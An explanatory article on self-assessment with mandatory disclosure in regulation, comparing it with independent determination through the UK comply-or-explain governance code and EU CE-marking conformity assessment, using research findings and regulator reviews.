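# Self-assessment with mandatory disclosure as an alternative to independent determination

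## What does it mean for a firm to judge its own compliance and publish the reasons?

Self-assessment with mandatory disclosure is a method of regulation in which a firm decides whether it meets a rule and must by law publish its decision and reasons, or keep them ready for an authority. Companies on the London stock market report on their boards this way. Manufacturers do much the same for many of the electrical goods they sell in the European Union, and companies with publicly traded shares do it when they decide what their investors need to know. The usual alternative is to let a regulator, an auditor or a laboratory decide, often before the firm may go ahead.

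### Writing, deciding and checking

A rule for firms creates three jobs: writing the rule, deciding whether a particular firm or product meets it, and checking that decision afterwards. A firm can do one of these jobs without doing the others, but people who argue about whether industry should "regulate itself" tend to treat all three as one.

More than one body may help write the rules. In the European Union's *Directive 2014/35/EU* (2014), which covers mains-voltage equipment, legislators set only general safety objectives. European standards bodies supply the technical detail, and a product that follows their harmonised standards is legally presumed to meet the objectives. A flawed rule undermines any assessment made against it. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards institute NIST, give the example of a coffee pot. If the standard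 covers only the electrical safety of the cord, the buyer learns nothing about the heating element from a pass.

A determination is the decision that a firm or product does or does not meet a rule, or that something has or has not crossed a threshold. Some thresholds are triggers, meaning that crossing them obliges the firm to act, as when a warehouse must draw up an emergency plan because it now stores more than fifty tonnes of a chemical. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards bodies publish for this field, treats the test, the review of its results, the decision and the statement that follows as four separate steps. A manufacturer that sends its product out for testing but decides for itself whether the product complies has therefore still made the determination.

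In self-assessment, the firm bound by a rule determines whether it complies. If a regulator, auditor or laboratory separate from the firm decides instead, that is independent determination. ISO/IEC counts an outside consultant's work as the firm's own if the consultant acts on the firm's behalf and under its control. Many people call self-assessment "self-certification", but Electropedia, an online technical dictionary, advises against that term in its entry on *first-party attestation* because readers may think it refers to the work of a certification body.

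Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to publish or show to an authority the determination, the reasons for it, or both. It mostly serves the people who check the determination, such as officials who test goods already on sale (market surveillance), shareholders, or anyone else who reads the firm's reasons and spots a mistake.

Self-regulation differs from all this because the regulated side also writes the rule. Ogus (1997) explains in *Self-Regulation* that lawyers normally use the word for a collective arrangement in which a trade or professional body makes rules for its members. The body has more or less autonomy from government, and its rules range from legally binding to purely voluntary. One old objection is that a body that makes and interprets the rules, judges breaches and imposes penalties holds powers that a constitution would normally divide. A firm that assesses itself against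 a public rule has far less power, because it can misjudge whether it complies but cannot change the rule.

Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed a hybrid of self-regulation and government oversight after research that included interviews with more than 200 senior executives. Each firm would write rules for its own circumstances, and a government agency would approve them or send them back as too weak. A compliance group inside the firm would do most of the inspecting, and government inspectors would audit the group. Breaking the rules would be a legal offence, even though the firm had written them. Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, calls the wider family of attempts to get firms to create their own internal rules "meta-regulation".

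| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who decides whether the firm meets it | Who checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment under a public rule | Legislature, regulator or standards body | The firm | Authorities, investors or the public, with the help of what the firm discloses |
| Independent determination | Legislature, regulator or standards body | A regulator, auditor or laboratory | The same outsider, and whoever supervises it |
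| Self-regulation by a trade body | The trade body | The trade body | The trade body, sometimes with a government watching |
| Braithwaite's hybrid | The firm, with an agency's approval | The firm's compliance group | Government auditors |

### One heater, two arrangements

Suppose a rule caps the temperature of a heater's front grille at 90 °C after an hour at full power. (The rule, the manufacturer and the figures are all invented.)

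Under self-assessment, the manufacturer's engineers pick a heater, run it for an hour and read the temperature from a sensor on the grille. They might pick a prototype that runs cooler than the heaters the factory will produce. Even with a representative heater, they might fix the sensor a few centimetres from the hottest spot, so that it shows 88 °C when the grille reaches 94 °C, four degrees over the limit. The engineers honestly record 88 °C, and a manager relies on that figure to pass the heater and sign a declaration of conformity, the statement by which a manufacturer takes legal responsibility for the claim that its product meets the law.

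In the dishonest version, the sensor is in the right place and shows 94, but the launch is three weeks away and the shops have placed their orders, so somebody types 88. The resulting file may match the honest one word for word.

Publishing reasons makes a firm's reasoning much easier to check than its facts. An outsider with the file could catch some of the honest mistakes, because the file may record that the engineers ran the test for forty minutes or include a photograph with the sensor in the wrong corner. But the invented 88 looks like any other number. A colleague who saw the reading could expose the lie that afternoon, if she were willing to. Anyone else would have to get a heater and measure it again, and an inspector, a rival manufacturer or a consumer magazine will usually do that after the heaters are in people's homes.

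Under independent determination, the manufacturer sends a heater to a laboratory, whose staff test it and decide whether it complies. They don't share the manufacturer's worry about the launch date, and if they test heaters every week, they probably know where a grille gets hottest. Any faults they find come to light before the first sale. But the manufacturer can still submit a hand-picked heater or switch to a cheaper thermostat a month after approval, and the technicians can misplace a sensor. If the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, the laboratory also has a reason to keep its customer happy. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another party's control and impartiality as objectivity about the result. A laboratory can be largely independent without being fully impartial.

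Real schemes of this kind need many checks to close those gaps. *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010), a notice from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), describes one. OSHA requires outside approval for most electrical equipment in workplaces. A recognised laboratory tests a representative unit and authorises the manufacturer to use the laboratory's mark. It then inspects each factory, typically two to four times a year, and OSHA's own staff audit the laboratories annually. The laboratory makes the decision on approval, but it may rely on tests the manufacturer ran if it has first qualified the manufacturer to run them.

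If the manufacturer also writes the rule, it can set the limit at 95 °C, correctly measure 94 °C and pass its heater. The file contains no errors or lies, and an inspector who repeats the test will agree with every figure in it.

### Who gets to read the reasons

A firm may have to disclose its reasons to the public or only to regulators, and the difference matters a lot. A person who buys a heater in the EU can see from the CE mark that the manufacturer has judged it compliant, but not why. Under the EU's directive, the manufacturer must keep the declaration and the technical file for ten years after the product goes on the market, and national authorities can ask to see them. Because the file is confidential, it can include design details that no firm would publish, and the authorities who read it can have the product taken off sale. If no official ever asks for the file, its only effect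 may be that compiling it made the engineers more careful.

Public disclosure lets outsiders scrutinize a firm's reasoning without waiting for an official to act. Journalists, customers, academics and competitors can read the document, and some will know the subject better than an inspector. But they have few formal powers and usually no right to see the underlying evidence. A firm that expects rivals and lawyers to read the document also has a motive to write as little as it can.

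Investors get their disclosure mostly through public documents, such as annual reports, but these cover what investors want to know. Shareholders can sell their shares, vote against directors and in some circumstances sue, which is more than the general public can do. But they care mainly about what the shares are worth, so an overheating grille interests them if a recall would be expensive, while a danger that fell entirely on strangers and cost the company nothing might not interest them at all.

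Three large systems give self-assessment a central place, each with its own main reader.

Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, a listed company must either follow a provision or state publicly why it did not, an approach known as "comply or explain". A public body writes the code, the company's board decides whether to comply and explains any departure, and the shareholders are supposed to judge whether the explanation is good enough.

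CE marking is the EU's system for products such as electrical equipment, toys and machinery. For many of these products, the manufacturer alone assesses whether the product meets its legal requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment, and authorities check a selection later. For some riskier products, the law requires assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU state has designated for this work.

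Securities law requires companies that offer shares to the public to disclose certain facts about themselves. For many of these, the test is whether the fact is material, meaning that it would matter to a reasonable investor. The company is the first to judge whether a fact meets that test. Regulators do not vouch for the investment, but they or the investors may take the company to court if its disclosures were misleading.

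### The case for and the case against

Supporters first argue that the firm knows its product best. Legislators wrote in the preamble to the EU directive that the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail, is therefore best placed to assess the product, and should alone have the duty to do so. Braithwaite adds that a company's own inspectors can use methods that government inspectors cannot. One quality manager suspected that his laboratory staff would dismiss any low reading for a drug's strength as an error and record 100%, so he occasionally gave them understrength samples to see whether they noticed. Government inspectors had no legal authority to do this. They also met employees whose company had told them to answer only the question asked, whereas the company's own compliance staff could ask anyone anything.

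A firm that judges its own compliance can decide sooner because it does not wait for a laboratory or an official to reach its case. If firms also help write the rules, those rules can change faster and fit better. Braithwaite gives the example of a newly discovered industrial carcinogen. A regulator may spend years on a rule that suits every industry, while individual firms could tighten their own rules at once. His hybrid allows this flexibility in the rules, and so to some extent does comply or explain, where a company can depart from a provision that does not suit it. The heater manufacturer does not have this flexibility, because its limit is fixed at 90 °C.

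There is also a moral argument for self-assessment, which is that a firm that must sign its own determination cannot pass the decision to anyone else. Some drug-company executives told Braithwaite that catching doctored research results was the health department's job, or that colleagues who could not agree on whether a drug was safe sometimes left the question to the regulator to avoid deciding.

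Supporters also say that the firm bears the cost. The firm does pay for its own assessment, and Braithwaite thinks this is fair because the price of the product then reflects what it costs to make it safely. But somebody still has to check the assessments, and self-assessment is cheap for the state only if the state does little of that checking. When the European Commission asked the United States to accept manufacturers' own declarations for low-risk electrical products, OSHA estimated that such a system could cost it about $360 million a year. Its laboratory programme cost it about $1 million, because the laboratories did most of the policing.

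However, the firm profits from a favourable answer. Braithwaite, who wanted firms to do more of their own regulating, conceded that being more capable does not make them more willing. He thought a firm left to itself will stop violations that cost it money or cost it nothing, and even some that pay in the short run, but will commonly ignore advice to do more. An internal compliance group does not solve this problem, because managers who cannot overrule it openly can still cut its budget or give it the worst offices. He proposed making it a crime for the head of the group to hide from the regulator that management had overruled it. He had no satisfactory answer to the worry that firms would write loopholes into their own rules.

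OSHA turned the Commission down, partly because of manufacturers' self-interest. It also objected that under a system of declarations, nobody checks beforehand whether a manufacturer is competent to test its product, and the authorities look for faulty goods only once they are on the market. The Commission had replied to the laboratories that manufacturers who mean to obey the law would test their prototypes anyway and correct the ones that failed, just as they do when a laboratory sends a product back. OSHA accepted that many would, but saw no reason to assume that a manufacturer would do so if it lacked the skill to find the defect or stood to lose money by finding it.

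## Has comply-or-explain worked in UK corporate governance?

Companies listed in London have had to report on their own boards against a published code since 1993. Most now follow most of its provisions, but those that depart from it have tended to explain their reasons badly. The regulator looked closely in 2020 and found that many companies claiming to follow the whole code had not shown that they did.

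### From the Cadbury Report to the 2024 Code

Comply or explain began with a committee chaired by Sir Adrian Cadbury. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set it up in 1991, after several large companies had failed with little warning in their accounts. The Cadbury Report (1992) contained a short code of best practice on matters such as outside directors and the audit committee. The code was not law, but the Stock Exchange required every listed company to state in its annual report whether it complied and, if not, why.

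Later committees extended the code, especially on directors' pay, and it became the Combined Code of 1998, which was stricter in places. Cadbury had accepted contracts of up to three years for executive directors, which make a failed director expensive to remove. The Combined Code recommended a year or less. After a review by Sir Derek Higgs, the 2003 version tightened the definition of an independent director and added a provision for boards to review their own performance. The FRC, which now writes the code, renamed it the UK Corporate Governance Code in 2010, rewrote it in 2018 and revised it again in 2024.

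The Code consists of broad principles and narrower provisions. Companies must apply all the principles and describe how they do so. One principle requires the board to set the company's purpose and values, and every director to act with integrity. Comply or explain covers only the provisions, many of which are easy to check. For example, the chair should not stay on the board for more than nine years, and at least half of the board should be independent.

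The legal duty to report comes from the listing rules, which a company accepts when it sells its shares on the main market, rather than from the Code. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2021) sets out what these rules required at the time. A company had to state in its annual report whether it had followed every relevant provision throughout the year. If it had not, it had to name the provisions, give its reasons and, where relevant, say how long the departure lasted. A company that departs from a provision therefore still complies with the listing rules if it reports the departure and explains it.

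No official has to approve the reasons. The preamble to the 1998 code left that judgement to shareholders "and others".

### How good were the explanations?

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, tracked 245 companies from the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies on the London market, from the end of 1998 to mid-2004. They left out financial firms because other regulations also shape their boards. They recorded whether each company complied with each of eight provisions in each year, which gave 10,288 cases.

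Compliance rose every year, from an average of 77% per provision at the start to 91% at the end. The biggest gains were in provisions that were new in the 1998 code. The share of companies that kept directors' contracts to a year or less rose from 35% to 80%, and the share with a senior independent director, someone other than the chairman to whom people can take their concerns, rose from 57% to 92%. The share of companies that departed from at least one of the eight provisions fell from more than 90% in 1998 to 44% by 2004.

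The explanations were much less impressive. Companies gave no reason for 17% of departures, although the code required one. Arcot and colleagues sorted the remaining reasons by whether they contained anything specific to the company that a reader could verify. The industrial group BBA, for instance, explained that it had not named a senior independent director in 1998 because three new outside directors had joined within the year and the board needed time to settle. Reuters, which had not named one either, said only that it considered the appointment "unnecessary at present". The researchers counted BBA's reason as specific and Reuters's as general. They did not assess whether specific reasons made business sense, so their count, if anything, overstates the quality of the explanations.

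They summed up their results as a hundred typical cases, each involving one company and one provision in one year. The company complies in about ninety. Of the other ten, two come with no reason, six with a general one and two with a specific one. The compliance figure of ninety is for the end of the study, and it was nearer 85 over the whole period. The main argument for comply or explain over a fixed rule is that some companies have good reasons not to comply. On this count, only about two cases in a hundred came with a reason that an outsider could examine.

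Companies gave better reasons for departing from some provisions than from others. Those without a senior independent director gave a specific reason more than 40% of the time, against 14% for those that departed from the provision on nomination committees. On three provisions, including the one that a third of the board should be non-executive directors, companies were more likely to give no reason than a specific one. Arcot and colleagues thought that little would be lost by making the provisions on the number and independence of non-executives compulsory. At least 95% of companies already followed them, and the rest gave little explanation.

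*A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance* (Shrives and Brennan, 2015) compares explanations from FTSE 350 companies, excluding investment trusts, in two periods.

| | 2004/5 | 2011/12 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies declaring a departure | 204 | 125 |
| The same as a share of the companies studied | 75% | 47% |
| Departures | 537 | 253 |
| Explanations | 438 | 208 |
| Average length of an explanation | 74 words | 87 words |
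| Share without a specific explanation | 55% | 60% |

Some explanations covered more than one departure, so subtracting one count from the other does not give the number of missing reasons. The table does show that explanations got longer without getting more specific. Specificity fell among the smaller companies in the index and held steady among the hundred largest. Shrives and Brennan suggest that the largest companies took more trouble because they are more in the public eye. Nearly all the explanations in both periods scored as difficult or very difficult on a standard readability test.

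Shrives and Brennan also ran 32 explanations for combining the jobs of chairman and chief executive through plagiarism-detection software. They found overlaps with the wording of the Code and with a surprising number of student essays, but little sign that companies were copying one another, which suggests that the explanations are vague for some other reason.

Auditors did not improve matters. They only had to check what companies disclosed about nine of the provisions, and did not have to assess the explanations. None raised a problem in either period. In 2004/5 the auditors of six companies cited the previous code's list of seven provisions instead of the current nine.

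The FRC read 100 annual reports in 2020 and found 74 departures, but only four explanations that it considered high quality. It wanted each explanation to give the background, a convincing rationale, the risks and what the company was doing about them, and a date for returning to compliance. This was a stricter test than Arcot and colleagues had applied, so the result does not mean that explanations had become worse since 2004. Still, some of the explanations would have failed almost any test. Sixteen companies declared that their chair had not been independent when first appointed, and the FRC found none of their reasons satisfactory. One chairman wrote that the board supported "my appointment as Chairman to retain my skills and experience".

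Five years later, the FRC (2025) reported that companies were increasingly giving clear reasons that fitted their own circumstances, but it did not publish a count comparable to the four out of 74. In November 2026, the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) again found the quality of explanations inconsistent and in need of improvement.

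### Companies that wrongly claimed to comply

Shrives and Brennan excluded every company that claimed full compliance, so their study could not show whether such claims were true. The FRC tested some of these claims in 2020, the first year all the companies it covers reported against the 2018 Code. Of the 100 companies in the FRC's *Corporate Governance Review 2020* (2020), 58 claimed to follow every provision. The accountancy firm Grant Thornton's *Corporate Governance Review 2020* (2020) found a similar share across the FTSE 350, at 59%, down from 73% under the old code a year earlier.

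The worst discrepancy concerned Provision 38, which was new. It recommends that companies contribute the same percentage of salary to executive directors' pensions as to those of other staff. The FRC found that 43 companies, about three in four of those claiming full compliance, did not show that they met this provision.

Some of the 43 may have complied with the provision, because the FRC included companies that published too little about their pensions for a reader to tell. But its other figures also suggest that many companies did not disclose their departures. Only 32% of the sample had aligned all their executive directors' pensions with those of their staff. According to the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2021), just 16% of the companies that had not done so in 2020 disclosed this.

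These companies had little need to hide the departure. Many directors had contracts that entitled them to the larger pension, and the FRC had expected this to prevent some companies from complying immediately. A decent explanation would have needed little more than a sentence about the contract and a date for ending the difference. The FRC concluded that too many companies were simply aiming to claim full compliance.

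Other false claims were just as easy to spot. The FRC cited a Grant Thornton count of 48 companies whose chair had been on the board for more than nine years. Only 31 of them declared a departure. One company in the FRC's own sample declared none even though its chair had served for over twenty years.

Provision 5 calls for the annual report to describe how the board considered the interests of groups such as employees and suppliers in its decisions. Many companies described those interests but not how they had affected the board's decisions. The FRC does not count this as compliance, but a company secretary might well have made the honest mistake of thinking it was enough.

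In 2021, 27 companies declared that they had departed from the pension provision, up from 11 the year before. They made up 43% of the companies that still did not comply with it, which implies that about 36 others did not declare their departure. The FRC said that companies that were not open about their compliance were misleading the reader, and it listed ten other provisions where it had found undisclosed departures.

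It is hard to tell how common the problem is now. The FRC's guidance *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (March 2026) mentions "several companies" that claimed full compliance despite a clear departure, and warns that such a discrepancy may make readers wonder what else in the annual report is wrong. But the FRC does not say how many companies it means or when it found them, and much of the guidance repeats the 2021 edition.

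The number of declared departures also does not show whether comply-or-explain has worked. In the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025), the number of companies declaring at least one departure, out of 100 sampled each year, fell from 73 in 2022 to 63, then 28, then 25. It rose to 39 in 2026. A fall can mean that companies are following more provisions or hiding more departures, and a rise can mean that they are following fewer provisions or reporting more honestly.

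Some of these changes have a good explanation. The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) attributes that year's drop mainly to pensions, as old contracts ran out or companies renegotiated them. By 2025 only three companies in the sample still had to explain a departure from Provision 38. The increase in 2026 is harder to interpret. The FRC presents it as companies making active use of the Code's flexibility. Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that the FRC also considers 39% broadly in line with a longer-term pattern of about a third. That is hard to reconcile with the 73 and 63 of only a few years earlier.

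### Did shareholders read the explanations?

If investors read explanations and thought they mattered, share prices should already reflect them. Arcot and colleagues tested this by forming two imaginary portfolios each year, one of companies that complied fully or gave specific reasons for not complying, and the other of companies that gave general reasons or none. The first returned 5% a year more than the second. After the researchers adjusted for company size and the ratio of book value to market value, the gap was more than 12% a year. Compliance by itself made no significant difference to returns.

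The researchers took this to mean that poor explanations are a sign of poor governance and that investors had not noticed. They acknowledged an important gap in their analysis, which did not control for momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well or badly to keep doing so. A struggling company might also put less effort into its governance report, in which case the poor explanation would be a result of its troubles. And 12% a year is a suspiciously large return to earn from documents that anyone can read for free. The finding is a reason to study explanations further, but I don't think it is strong enough to invest on.

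Companies' behaviour is better evidence that few shareholders were reading the explanations. Most companies that departed from a provision repeated the same explanation every year until they switched to full compliance. If investors had complained that the explanations were vague, companies might have given better ones instead. Any pressure they felt was to comply. In 2005 the chairman of the publisher Informa complained in the *Financial Times* that some shareholder organisations at best ignored explanations, and at worst criticised companies for not ticking every box.

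The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions that Arcot and colleagues studied. In 2004 it had no non-executive directors, no audit committee and no formal remuneration committee. It told shareholders that the board was mindful of the code and regularly reviewed the lack of non-executive directors. Shareholders apparently did not object while the company was doing well.

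Morrison then took over a rival, Safeway, and in July 2004 issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history. Three more followed in quick succession. Over the next year its shares underperformed the FTSE 100 by nearly 40%. Under pressure from shareholders, it appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more independent ones by September. The chief executive resigned, and Sir Ken Morrison gave up his operational role. Nobody can say whether a more conventional board would have handled the takeover better. Shareholders had known for years that the board had no non-executive directors, but they began to insist on them only after losing money.

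MacNeil and Li (2006), in *Comply or Explain*, reached a similar conclusion about companies that repeatedly departed from the code. Investors seemed to excuse these companies if their shares performed well, whatever explanation they had written. This saves investors effort, but good governance is supposed to prevent the kind of trouble that lowers the share price, and investors who wait for the price to fall will scrutinise the board only after the damage.

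Shareholders sometimes act on particular provisions, especially those about pay. In 2021 the FRC found a few companies that had received more than 20% of votes against their pay policy because directors' pensions were out of line. But boards can be slow to respond. Under the Code, a company that receives a vote of that size should publish an update within six months, and the FRC found in 2020 that 40% of the companies whose updates were due had not published one.

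### Higher standards or box-ticking?

The Code's defenders can point to the spread of the practices it recommends. Between 1998 and 2004, companies moved closer to its recommendations in thousands of decisions about contracts and board seats, though no statute required them to. They did the same with directors' pensions twenty years later. Other countries, including Germany and Austria, have adopted the comply-or-explain approach.

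It is less clear how much of this the Code caused. The collapse of the American companies Enron and WorldCom in 2001 and 2002 made investors everywhere more interested in governance, and Arcot and colleagues had no comparison group of similar companies without a code. Still, compliance rose most on the provisions that were new or stricter in 1998, as one would expect if the Code had an effect.

A company can also follow the provisions without being well run. Moore (2009), in *Whispering Sweet Nothings*, questioned how far an informal code enforced by the market can change what boards do. A board can have the right committees, and its directors can meet every test of independence, yet never ask a difficult question. An outsider could not learn this from a compliance statement, and a fixed legal rule about committees would have the same weakness.

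Keay (2014), in *Comply or explain in corporate governance codes*, argued that shareholders had not policed companies' statements adequately and that a regulator should oversee those statements. Shareholders may neglect this task because a fund with small stakes in hundreds of companies would have to do all the work of reading each explanation carefully and arguing with the board, but would share the benefit with every other shareholder.

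The FRC's answer has changed. In 2020 it mostly blamed companies. It expected to become a new regulator, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority, and hoped for stronger powers to deal with poor reporting, but it was still the FRC in November 2026. In its March 2026 guidance, the FRC puts more of the blame on readers, saying that some of them have turned a flexible framework into a compliance exercise. It argues that a reasoned explanation is better evidence of good governance than ticking boxes. The FRC (2026) announced the guidance as help for investors and for proxy advisers, the firms that advise shareholders how to vote, and it encourages both to view well-explained departures favourably.

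This is a fair response to investors who penalise a company for every departure from the code. If a proxy adviser recommends voting against any chair who has served ten years, the company has little reason to write a good explanation and some reason not to disclose the chair's tenure. But it does not answer Keay's argument. The 2003 version of the code already told institutional shareholders to consider explanations carefully and avoid box-ticking, and after more than twenty years of such encouragement, few shareholders read explanations carefully. The FRC itself reads only about 100 annual reports a year for its review, after publication.

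On this evidence, the Code has spread standard practices well but handled exceptions poorly. Much of its success came from companies deciding that complying was easier than explaining. That may be a good outcome where nearly every company should follow the provision anyway, but where companies differ, the system depends on somebody reading their explanations.

British regulators still have confidence in comply-or-explain. *Corporate Law Update*, a bulletin reproduced on the legal news site Mondaq, reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, which now runs the listing rules, had planned to make some of its new sustainability disclosures mandatory. After consulting, it put all of them on a comply-or-explain basis for financial years starting in 2027 or later.

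### Boards must now vouch for their own controls

Provision 29, the most important change in the 2024 Code, calls for a judgement that outsiders will find far harder to check than how long a chair has served. It concerns internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors, fraud and other trouble, such as requiring two people to approve any large payment. For financial years that began on or after 1 January 2026, the board must monitor these controls and review at least once a year whether they work, according to an earlier issue of Mondaq's *Corporate Law Update* (2026). The review has to cover every material control, including those over finance, operations and legal compliance.

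The board must then describe in the annual report how it did this, and declare whether the material controls were effective on the last day of the financial year. If any were not, it must describe them and what it is doing about them. The 1998 code only called for directors to review the controls each year and report that they had done so. In its *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2022), the FRC still complained that many companies did not explain how they had assessed whether their systems worked.

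The board decides which controls are material, and the Code does not require an auditor's opinion on the declaration, whereas US law requires one for many listed companies. Provision 29 is also subject to comply or explain, so a board may decline to make the declaration if it gives a reason. Because the declaration refers to a single day, a board could still declare its controls effective if one failed in March but worked again by the end of December.

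Some companies have worried that a cyberattack soon after the board declared its controls effective would make the board look foolish or dishonest. The FRC has replied that the declaration is no guarantee against later incidents, and that companies should not reveal the specific technical defences they use. Both answers are sensible, but they make it hard for shareholders to judge whether a declaration was right. A successful attack would not show that the board had been wrong, and the company would probably not publish the evidence that could.

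In the FRC's 2026 sample, 92 of the 100 companies reported preparing for Provision 29. Some companies had disclosed weaknesses in their controls before they had to, according to *Corporate Reporting* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's summary of the FRC's review. The FRC expects reporting under the new provision to begin in 2027.

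## How does self-declared CE marking work, and how often are the declarations wrong?

A manufacturer that puts a CE mark on a toy has to show its reasons for declaring that the toy complies only to the authorities, so parents can't check them. Shareholders, by contrast, can read a British company's reasons for departing from the governance code, though few do. When the authorities test CE-marked products, they often find that a third or more break some rule. But they mostly test products they already suspect, and many of the faults are in the paperwork, so nobody knows what share of all declarations is wrong.

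### How a wooden duck gets its CE mark

Under the EU's Toy Safety Directive of 2009, a manufacturer must first analyse a toy's hazards. If the toy is a wooden duck on wheels that a toddler pulls by a cord, a wheel could come off and choke the child, the cord could tighten around the child's neck, and the paint could contain lead. The manufacturer must also consider fire, hygiene, electricity and radioactivity, though some of these need little analysis for a duck without a battery.

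The harmonised standards that supply the technical detail for toys include the EN 71 series. To test a wheel on a toy duck, an engineer pulls it with a force of 90 newtons, about the weight of nine kilograms. If the wheel comes off, she puts it in a small cylinder that represents a young child's throat, and if it fits inside, the duck fails. In another test, she uses dilute acid to imitate a child's stomach and measures how much lead the acid draws out of the paint.

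A duck that passes all the tests in the relevant standards is presumed to conform, and authorities can overturn that presumption only with evidence. A standard creates this presumption only once the European Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

The manufacturer can then use Module A, officially called "internal production control". This is the simplest form of conformity assessment, and no outsider takes part. The manufacturer compiles a technical file with the drawings, the hazard analysis, the standards it applied and the test results. It must also run its factory so that every duck matches the design in the file. Then it signs the declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the duck or its packaging and starts selling.

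Manufacturers using Module A may still hire a laboratory, and some firms pay for outside help that the law does not require. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the New Legislative Framework* (2022), a review of the common rules behind most CE marking, asked 82 companies and trade associations how often they or their members used outside assessors, whether or not they had to. Thirty-six answered always or often, and three answered never. Under Module A, the mark looks the same whether or not a laboratory tested the product.

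The evaluation cites 2004 research in which consumers often took the CE mark as a sign of where a product came from, or as proof that an authority had tested and approved it. For some products, such as radio equipment, the manufacturer must also supply the declaration or put it online. But a declaration is usually a signed page or so that names the product, the laws and the standards, while the test results stay in the technical file.

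Even good paperwork, including the technical file, may be a poor guide to whether a device meets the law. In 2018 the national authorities that police electromagnetic interference tested devices that send data through a home's electrical wiring. EMC ADCO's *10th EMC Market Surveillance Campaign 2018*, the report by their joint working group, states that 87% of the declarations they inspected had no problems, but nearly three quarters of the devices failed the technical tests. The authorities asked for the technical file in 20 cases, received 16 and found nothing wrong with 13.

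### Which products need an outside assessor?

Suppose the manufacturer gives the duck a gel pad that parents can warm in a microwave, and that no harmonised standard covers burns from such a pad. Module A is no longer enough. The manufacturer has to send a sample duck to a notified body for a type examination. The notified body studies the design and the sample, then decides whether to issue a certificate. The manufacturer must also do this if a standard exists but it has not followed all of the standard. Even with a certificate, the manufacturer has to make sure that every later duck matches the sample, and it still signs the declaration.

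Toy manufacturers may therefore assess their own products only where somebody else has already turned the law into precise tests. This condition is sensible because a manufacturer has less room for wishful thinking when pulling a wheel with a fixed force than when deciding, without a set test, whether a toy is safe.

Self-declaration works badly when the standards are late. A trade association told the European Commission that when a new directive on radio equipment began to apply, the Official Journal had not yet listed about a third of the updated standards. Manufacturers that could not rely on a standard had to go to notified bodies, which struggled with the number of requests. The evaluation presents this need for a notified body as the general consequence of a missing standard, but it depends on the product. Manufacturers of mains-voltage equipment assess it themselves whether or not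 a standard exists.

EU legislators choose from eight basic procedures, Modules A to H, and prescribe one or more of them in each product law according to risk. A single law may prescribe different procedures for different products. A manufacturer of sunglasses can declare that they comply without any outside assessment. A bicycle helmet needs a type examination, and a harness that protects a roofer from falling needs both a type examination and continuing outside checks on production. Gas cookers, lifts and explosives also need a notified body.

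Under the law, whether a manufacturer may assess its own product depends only on the type of product. A careless manufacturer may assess its own kettles, but even a careful one may not assess its own harnesses. A firm's record matters only later, when authorities decide whom to inspect.

Notified bodies have problems too. Commission officials responsible for marine equipment found that some were letterbox companies that had no permanent full-time staff in the country that had designated them and left the work to parent companies outside the EU. But supervision has become stricter. National authorities suspended or withdrew two to four designations a year before 2013, 72 in 2013 and 160 in 2016. The number has since fallen to a few dozen a year.

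### Catching bad products after they go on sale

Once a product is on sale, national authorities can check it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) requires them to inspect documents and, where appropriate, test samples on an "adequate scale", which it does not define. They must choose what to check based on risk factors that include the product's hazards, the firm's past violations, and consumer complaints or media reports. If a firm presents a report from an accredited laboratory, they must take it into account.

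The authorities can demand the technical file, inspect premises without warning, and buy samples under a false identity and take them apart. If the duck's wheel comes off, they will normally ask the manufacturer to correct the fault. If it refuses, they can ban sales, withdraw the duck from shops or order a recall from people's homes. A finding against the duck in one country also holds in the others, unless an authority there investigates and reaches the opposite conclusion.

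Authorities warn one another about dangerous products through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system. Recall rules became stricter in December 2024, according to Legal 500's *The General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR) In Practice* (2026), a guide for lawyers. A company recalling a product must directly contact every affected customer it can identify and offer a free remedy. The remedy requirement is new in EU product safety law.

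Authorities use these powers on very few products. In 2024 they checked 102 products for every million inhabitants, according to *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament. That comes to roughly 46,000 checks across the EU. The Commission calls market surveillance "insufficient".

The system is weakest against goods that foreign sellers post directly to customers. The 2019 regulation requires most CE-marked products to have a responsible person in the EU, who may be the manufacturer, an importer, an authorised representative or, failing those, the company that runs the warehouse. That person must make sure that the declaration and technical file exist, and must cooperate if the product proves dangerous. But if a seller in Shenzhen posts a toy straight to a family in Lyon, there may be no importer or European warehouse. *Konec jedovatých hraček*,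 in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, reports that for parcels from Chinese marketplaces, the responsible person is often missing or exists only on paper. French inspectors can't walk into a factory in Shenzhen, and a seller can evade a ban by returning under another name.

The number of parcels has also grown much faster than the number of inspections. According to Ashton, 4.6 billion low-value consignments entered the EU in 2024, up from 1.4 billion in 2022. Over the same two years, customs checks on whether products complied fell from 203 to 82 per million imports, or about one in 12,000.

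Online marketplaces could do some of the checking, but the EU's Digital Services Act does not make them liable for products that others sell through them. It only requires them to identify their traders and give those traders a place to post the legally required information. In a sweep of online listings, with results published in July 2025, authorities found that only 52% gave the required manufacturer details. They also found 16 offers of products that Safety Gate already listed as dangerous. In six cases, a product reappeared after a large marketplace had removed it.

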